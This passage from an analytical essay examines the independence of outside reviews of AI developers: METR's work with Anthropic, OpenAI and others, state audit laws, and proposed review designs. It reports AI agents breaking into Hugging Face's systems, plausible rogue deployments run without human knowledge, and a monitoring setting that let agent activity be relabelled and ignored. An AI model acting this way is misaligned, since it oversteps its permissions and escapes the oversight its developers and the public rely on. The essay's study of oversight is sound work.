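Suppose a plan has 20 real problems. A reviewer finds 15 of them and also raises five mistaken objections, so her draft lists 20 problems, which happens to be the right number. The developer explains the five mistakes, and she correctly removes them. Nobody tells her about the five problems she missed, so her final list has 15. Each correction made the review more accurate, but together they made the plan look better than it was.

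Readers who have both versions of a review can check each deleted issue against the developer's revised report. If the relevant passage changed, the developer probably fixed the problem or withdrew the claim. If it didn't, the reviewer changed her mind, and readers can ask why. But they can't check an explanation given in private or see objections she raised only in conversation.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, and anyone is unlikely to find out soon whether METR was right. A model with a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe and a model with a 0.01% chance will both almost certainly appear safe in their first year.

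### Four companies in one report

METR reached a more worrying conclusion when it assessed several companies together for its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large one if the company was actively investigating.

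According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which collects METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which pieces of their non-public evidence METR could publish, so they could keep a damaging fact secret. They had no editorial control over the public report and couldn't veto it.

Three things may explain the starker result. METR was asking its own question instead of judging a developer's argument. Four companies shared the bad news, so each had less to lose. The report also covered a period of time instead of a single model's release, which gave the companies less control over when METR looked. One report can't show which of these mattered most, or whether METR would have reached the same conclusion under the terms of its earlier reviews.

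Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR said they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Charnock and colleagues credit the assessment with finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities, though it involved one person and only part of the monitoring system.

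Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports remained largely optional. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. METR can review only the material it is given access to, however well it behaves as a reviewer.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved and why.

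METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

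The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. It left out related misbehaviour that had begun in training in May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The team also agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The answers to these questions could probably have embarrassed OpenAI most. The questions may also have been too much for three people to investigate in a few days.

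The original plan allowed two days on site. After the team pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits, the team relied on about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the team eventually reviewed about 1,300 records. The investigators wrote that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. Exchanges over drafts had shortened the list of criticisms at Anthropic, but at OpenAI they gave the reviewers more evidence.

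The team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so it could not test how that model would behave in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it deprived the team of important evidence. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to request what it wanted.

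The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the break-in. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warned that its summaries might be too charitable. They found no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have caught it. Even if the three human reviewers were completely independent, their software could have given them a softened account.

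### Edits to tone

OpenAI could not stop the team from describing the general scope and terms of its work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

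OpenAI also gave feedback on other matters, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In its October 2025 review, METR had specifically denied changing its tone because of Anthropic's publication review. The OpenAI edits may have made the report fairer and easier to understand, but METR published only one version, so readers can't compare the wording before and after, as they can with the March review of Anthropic.

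In a footnote, the investigators say that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

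Reviewers very rarely admit this, and the admission is stronger evidence of access dependence than an outsider's suspicion. More investigations would presumably benefit the public as well as METR, so the motive was not simply selfish. But the report reads the same whether a reviewer softens a sentence to protect future investigations or to protect her job. The footnote doesn't identify which judgement calls were affected or by how much, so readers can't correct for the effect.

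Buck of Redwood Research had said that his group relied little on official relationships with developers. That might have made the team's Redwood member freer to be blunt, but that researcher was under contract to METR, and all three members signed the same report.

In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, some readers thought the word "independent" was wrong. One commenter argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked, refuse future access and stop providing free use of its models. Another objected to the small team and narrow questions. Both were angrier with OpenAI than with the investigators, whose work the first commenter praised. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more evidence, and that the report was much better than the company's own account alone.

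OpenAI did not have complete control, because the report describes its own limits and many alarming findings. One of the investigators also wrote a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, so the terms evidently allowed investigators to express alarm publicly. But OpenAI chose the period, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and could remove non-public details, which gave it a great deal of influence over an independent investigation.

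The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the firms as independent, and a news reader could easily miss the footnote about judgement calls in a report of about 90 pages. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit.

### Pressure on a reviewer's contacts

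Pressure on a reviewer's contacts inside a company can weaken a review even if nobody pressures the reviewer. She knows only some of the right questions to ask and depends on staff to tell her what she doesn't know to ask about. Suppose ten facts would each make her verdict harsher. She asks about four of them, and staff volunteer three of the other six, so she learns seven. If pressure makes the staff nervous and they volunteer only one, she learns five. Her review is then milder, even though her fee, access and right to publish have not changed and she reports everything she knows.

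Employees usually have more to lose than reviewers. Suppose a job is worth $1 million to a researcher, and volunteering an awkward fact raises the chance of losing it by two percentage points. The expected cost is $20,000, more than the $15,000 a harsh review cost the reviewer in the earlier example. If a colleague's dismissal raises the added risk to five points, the expected cost becomes $50,000. The employee also can't expect public credit for speaking up, because the reviewer has to keep her sources confidential.

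This effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true. Even if the three researchers clearly broke a reasonable policy, colleagues who don't know exactly what they did wrong may decide to tell METR as little as possible. If colleagues know where the line is, a justified dismissal should deter only disclosure that the policy forbids. The letter describes a fear that permitted disclosure will be deterred too, but there is no public measurement of whether this has happened.

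METR's reviews have often benefited from candid staff. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and thanked them for being forthcoming. Anthropic's staff told METR about a flawed experiment and the missing survey answer. The observer of the Meta election studies had heard that staff there tended to answer precise questions without volunteering more, and METR would have learned less from such staff.

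Nervous staff also make silence harder to interpret. In the October 2025 review, METR asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the risk report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. A reviewer might start with a 20% suspicion that a developer's report contains a serious misstatement. If staff would report a misstatement half the time, their silence lowers her suspicion to 11%. If they are frightened and would report it only 5% of the time, her suspicion falls only to 19%. A reviewer who doesn't know how frightened the staff are may be far too reassured by their silence.

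The reviewer may not notice that anything has changed. If a company refuses her request for a document, she can say so in her review, as METR did when it couldn't question the main model at OpenAI. But if a contact decides not to tell her that the document exists, she has no refusal to report.

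## Arrangements for choosing, paying and protecting confidential reviewers

METR negotiated separately with each company, and the terms ranged from a full veto over publication to a limited right to redact. Lawmakers and researchers have begun to write general rules. Most of these apply only to the largest AI companies and wouldn't bind the director's group of twenty, but her donors could copy the parts that work.

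### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

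The company still has considerable power over the auditor. It chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and can hire a more lenient one the next year, because the audit rules don't require rotation or restrict dismissal. The company also redacts the report, and state officials have a right only to a redacted copy. The company must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full report for years, but the law doesn't require anyone else to keep a full copy.

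The audit is also narrower than a review of a research agenda. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. A company might pass by perfectly following a weak plan. Such an auditor could confirm that the director tested her detector as promised without asking whether 31 misses out of 40 should end the project.

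Illinois's AI safety law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The larger sum is at most 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. Anthropic therefore helped shape the terms of its own audit, though companies often know best which rules are workable.

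### Rules that leave room to choose

California and New York require less of large developers, who only have to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California also passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers of AI systems, but no company has to hire one.

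The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, since its signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. But the code entitles those outsiders only to "appropriate" access, a term that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note it doesn't define. They add that evaluators often get limited access and little time.

The companies' own policies contain similar wording. Anthropic has promised outside evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI has promised them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This approach makes sense when experts are scarce, but it also lets developers choose when to be reviewed.

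Some proposals might weaken reviewers' incentives to be strict. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot in which companies that pass verification gain evidence that supports them in civil lawsuits, which makes a favourable verdict worth money. A federal draft bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This could protect honest critics from angry companies, but it would also shield careless verifiers, and the threat of lawsuits may be one of the things that keeps financial auditors careful.

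### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors with desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. In October, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague.

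Embedded assessors can find problems that a document would not show. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its researcher found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A reviewer embedded in the director's office might come across the detector's test results even if the director had left the appendix out of the eighty pages.

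Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have the same access as the developer's comparable staff. The developer should give the assessor a specific reason for refusing any request. Charnock and colleagues also want a way for serious or unresolved concerns to reach the board, and eventually a government body. The director's reviewers need this too, since Andersen's repeated complaints about Enron's partnerships never reached Enron's directors.

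Assessors who work in the developer's offices may grow close to the staff, and the staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' findings be reviewed periodically by fellow assessors who don't work at the developer. Even then, some deception may go unnoticed. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

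### Choosing and paying

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed alternative to hand-picking. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, which would prevent the director from rejecting strangers until only her friends remained.

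The administrator could also take over contacting potential reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such terms would be hard to enforce if a group could contact reviewers privately, but an administrator who contacted all of them would know how many declined and how many reviews went unused.

Financial rules catch some conflicts of interest but miss personal ties, such as having once shared an office with the director. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a proposal that evaluators step aside if they or an immediate relative own shares in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded assessments exclude evaluators with significant commercial ties to the developer.

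A pooled fund gives reviewers less reason to please one client, but it matters who controls the pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies create one voluntarily, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the founding members and providing the initial funding. This could start sooner than a fund that needs a new law. But companies could leave it, and their own industry body would set it up.

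A large payment in advance helps protect reviewers' independence for a while. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board for six years. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts, and no one can end a member's contract unless separate trustees agree. But Meta still decides whether to add more money, so the board depends on Meta in the long term.

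Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding for AI assessments unpredictable and insufficient. Such funding can also create a conflict of interest that company money would not. If one foundation funds both the director's group and the organisation that reviews it, a harsh review implies that the foundation wasted its money on the group. The reviewer might therefore soften the review, even though the director has no power over him.

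Government funding adds a funder with different interests, though it may also bring political pressure. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Neither controls its income alone, and its separate research and review committees work independently of both. The director's group would be safer with two donors who disagree with each other about her agenda than with two who both admire it.

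### Access, redactions and stored drafts

Some inspectors don't need permission to return. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and federal examiners have a continuous presence at the largest banks. A closed group could similarly guarantee reviewers access for a fixed term and have an outsider decide whether a reviewer has broken the rules.

A guarantee could greatly change a reviewer's incentives. In the earlier example, a harsh review had an expected cost to the reviewer of $15,000. If a guarantee cut the added chance of losing access from 30 percentage points to five, that cost would fall to $2,500, and the chance of exposure needed to keep the reviewer honest would fall from 15% to 2.5%. The pressure to be lenient would return as the guarantee neared its end, unless someone outside the group decided on renewals.

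The group could still withhold documents from reviewers who are guaranteed access to the models. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what evidence they need before they start, that a neutral body settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result. Under these rules, the director would gain less by leaving out the appendix, if the reviewers knew enough to ask for it.

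Charnock and colleagues want to limit developers to narrow redactions and have the assessor state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the public would still learn that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it gives them a public veto. Donors should treat its use as a bad sign, although a developer might also withdraw to protect a real secret.

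Charnock and colleagues mention that a third party could hold assessors' notes to prevent leaks. If the third party also kept every draft, it could let an auditor compare them for evidence of softening. But a court may demand any records that are kept. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A group's lawyers may therefore prefer that reviewers write down as little as possible.

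### Rotation, waiting periods and second checks

Rotating reviewers can limit how close they get to staff, but in a small field it may replace the only person who understands the research agenda with someone who doesn't.

Waiting periods are meant to keep reviewers from favouring a developer in the hope of a job there. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods in both directions, so that people who had just left a developer also couldn't immediately audit it. However, a year's wait may only delay the reward, and it could deter good reviewers. Charnock and colleagues note that the same kind of rule can stop an assessor from taking secrets straight to a competitor, so developers have their own reason to support it.

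Second checks work best if reviewers can't predict them. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body examine the most important evaluations, any that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An evaluator who had reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the work at its own expense. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding test cases among evaluators' ordinary assignments, much as the director's board could plant a known error in the agenda. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These checks need people who can judge the work, and nobody currently certifies AI evaluators.

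### Rewards for flaws and tests designed by opponents

Kalkar and colleagues advise against paying evaluators more for finding more failures. If the board offered $2,000 for every confirmed flaw, a reviewer who spent ten days finding five mislabelled charts would earn $10,000, while one who spent them examining whether the agenda's main premise was true might earn nothing, because nobody could confirm the answer. Drawing on Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for paid opponents, the board could instead offer one critic a single prize for a flaw serious enough to change the plan, provided that a second reader confirmed the facts.

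When a test could settle a dispute, the two sides can try an adversarial collaboration, in which they design the test together and write down beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method. A sceptic and the detector's designer might agree to test the detector on 40 new models that had learned deception on their own, and to stop that part of the work if it caught fewer than 20. If the detector's true success rate were 9 in 40, as in the earlier test, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing.

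It would then be hard for the sceptic to dismiss a success or for the designer to explain away a failure. But they might both overlook the same question, and the test wouldn't show whether those 40 models resembled future dangerous systems. The group could also still tune the detector for the test unless somebody else chose the models.

### The arrangements compared

Much of the evidence in the table comes from other fields, and some of it concerns several changes made at once.

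| Arrangement | Strongest evidence for or against | Main cost | Capture left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | | | |
| By the group | British grant reviewers gave the top grade 59% of the time if the applicant nominated them, and 17% otherwise | Donors learn little from a favourable verdict | Both selection and dependence |
| By a funder | Open Philanthropy's reviewers were severe about MIRI in 2016 | The funder needs expert advice | The funder's hope that its past grants were good |
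| By a regulator | Chinese auditors in a survey experiment were more independent when managers didn't appoint them | Officials who know the field | Political pressure |
| By lot | False passes in Gujarat fell by about 80%, with fixed fees and back-checks also in place | Some reviewers fit the work poorly | Assumptions that the whole pool shares |
| A known opponent | Sincere dissenters helped groups more than devil's advocates did | Exaggeration, as with Team B | The opponent's own bias |
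| **Payment** | | | |
| Fee from the group | Standard & Poor's raised its ratings after it began charging issuers | Readers have to discount praise | The wish for repeat business |
| Pooled fund | Gujarat's central pool, as part of the same reforms | A law or a binding agreement | Access dependence, and pressure on the fund's administrator |
| Philanthropy | METR took no company money and called one report's evidence inadequate | Unreliable income | Dependence on one funder, who may also support the group |
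| State | JASON survived lost contracts because other agencies and Congress wanted its work | Public money and slow contracts | Pressure from the agency that pays |
| **Access** | | | |
| Revocable | METR's wish for good relations with companies affected its judgement calls at OpenAI | Critics may hold back | Access dependence |
| Guaranteed for a term | Analysts who downgraded a company tended to lose access, which supports a guarantee only indirectly | The group can't quickly remove a poor reviewer | Pressure before renewal, and staff who volunteer little |
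| **Publication** | | | |
| Veto | Anthropic did not use its veto against METR's harsh review in May 2026 | Readers may never see bad findings | Reviewers who avoid what the group might block |
| Redaction only | METR's starkest conclusion came in a report that no company could veto | Arguments over what is secret | Damaging facts that are also real secrets |
| All drafts with a third party | METR's two published drafts showed a softened phrase that its list of deletions left out | Another copy that could leak or end up in court | Softening before the first draft |
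| **Other protections** | | | |
| Rotation | Audited profits in Italy were of lower quality for three years after a change of auditor | Each newcomer has to learn the work | Selection of a mild successor |
| Waiting period | Analysts seemed to flatter future employers in their last year | Fewer recruits | Friendship and access dependence |
| Back-checks | Gujarat auditors seem to have reported more accurately once they noticed checks | One more person sees the secrets | Claims that nobody can verify |
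| Rewards for confirmed flaws | Reported pollution in Gujarat jumped when a bonus for accuracy began | Reviewers hunt for trivial errors | Flawed premises |
| Adversarial collaboration | Meta's academics fixed their plans in advance, but Meta changed its algorithm during the study | Months of joint work | Questions that both sides leave out |

### A design for a group of twenty

The following design is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose the director's field has eight qualified outsiders, and seven of them accept her agenda's main premise. Of those seven, three are friends of her staff, two hope to use the group's models, and two have no tie to the group. If she drew three reviewers by lot from all eight, she would have only a 38% chance of including the one sceptic.

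The donors instead hire an administrator from outside the field, perhaps a retired manager of university research. The administrator gives the sceptic one of the three places. The friends comment on the director's drafts but give no verdict, since friendship seems to affect verdicts more than comments. The administrator draws the other two reviewers by lot from the remaining four outsiders, which gives at least one of the two people with no tie a place 83% of the time. The director can object to a reviewer only if she documents a conflict.

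All three reviewers get two years of access to the group's models, whatever they write. Before seeing any results, each writes down how many misses would make the detector's failure critical. They also receive an index of the group's 40 experiments, and the administrator picks ten at random for them to read in full. If the director's summary leaves out four damaging experiments, there is a 70% chance that the ten include at least one of them. The check only works if the index is complete, so a staff member other than the director should compile it from the group's computing records.

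The three reviewers write separately. A statistician from a neighbouring field then back-checks one review, chosen at random. If the check detects softening half the time, a reviewer who softens a review has a 17% chance of being caught, well above the 2.5% needed when access is guaranteed. Like any back-check, this works only for claims that a second person can verify.

The administrator keeps every draft and decides what to redact. The group's board sees the full reviews. The donors see all three verdicts and severity ratings, the reasons with secrets removed, and a list of everyone who refused to take part. If the sceptic and the director's staff still disagree about the detector, the board pays for the test on 40 new models.

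Paying each reviewer $15,000, the statistician $8,000 and the administrator $17,000 would cost $70,000. That is about 0.6% of the group's planned spending over the next three years, assuming it spends $4 million a year ($12 million in total).

The design depends heavily on one sceptic. If he refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement, the donors can appoint a devil's advocate, but the evidence suggests this would work less well. Strict rotation is impossible because only five people can give verdicts and each round needs three. The donors could keep the same reviewers for the two years and change the statistician instead. They would also have to accept bad news from an administrator they hired themselves.

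### Leaks, scarce experts and hostile reviewers

Developers worry that outsiders will leak secrets. Suppose everyone who knows the agenda has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With 20 staff, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. The design adds eight people, including the three friends, which raises the chance to 25%, or 22% without the friends. An increase from 18% to 25% might be too much for a method of building dangerous AI, but it seems acceptable for most test results, since knowing about the detector's 31 misses would help few people do harm.

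Reading documents on the group's own computers, with no copies leaving the office, would reduce the risk further. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor with a strict waiting period could in some ways be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be able to go directly to a competitor. Tight security can also limit the review, because a reviewer who sees only the files chosen for her can't follow up a surprise.

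The shortage of experts doesn't justify letting the director choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations combine their expertise under one lead evaluator, and under the design, somebody from outside the field does the back-check.

A hostile reviewer could do damage, as Team B's errors suggest. Developers can reasonably ask to correct factual mistakes before publication and to publish a reply. They have a weaker case for removing a reviewer because they expect him to be harsh. In this design, removing the sceptic would leave no reviewer who doubts the agenda's main premise. The donors can limit the damage by relying on his factual claims only after the statistician has checked them, and by reading his opinions on the premise alongside the other two reviews.

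Charnock and colleagues also argue that voluntary reviews expose careful developers to embarrassment and legal risk, while developers that refuse review stay protected. The director could face the same disadvantage if her review became known and rival groups had none. A donor who funds several closed groups could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring the same kind of review from all of them.
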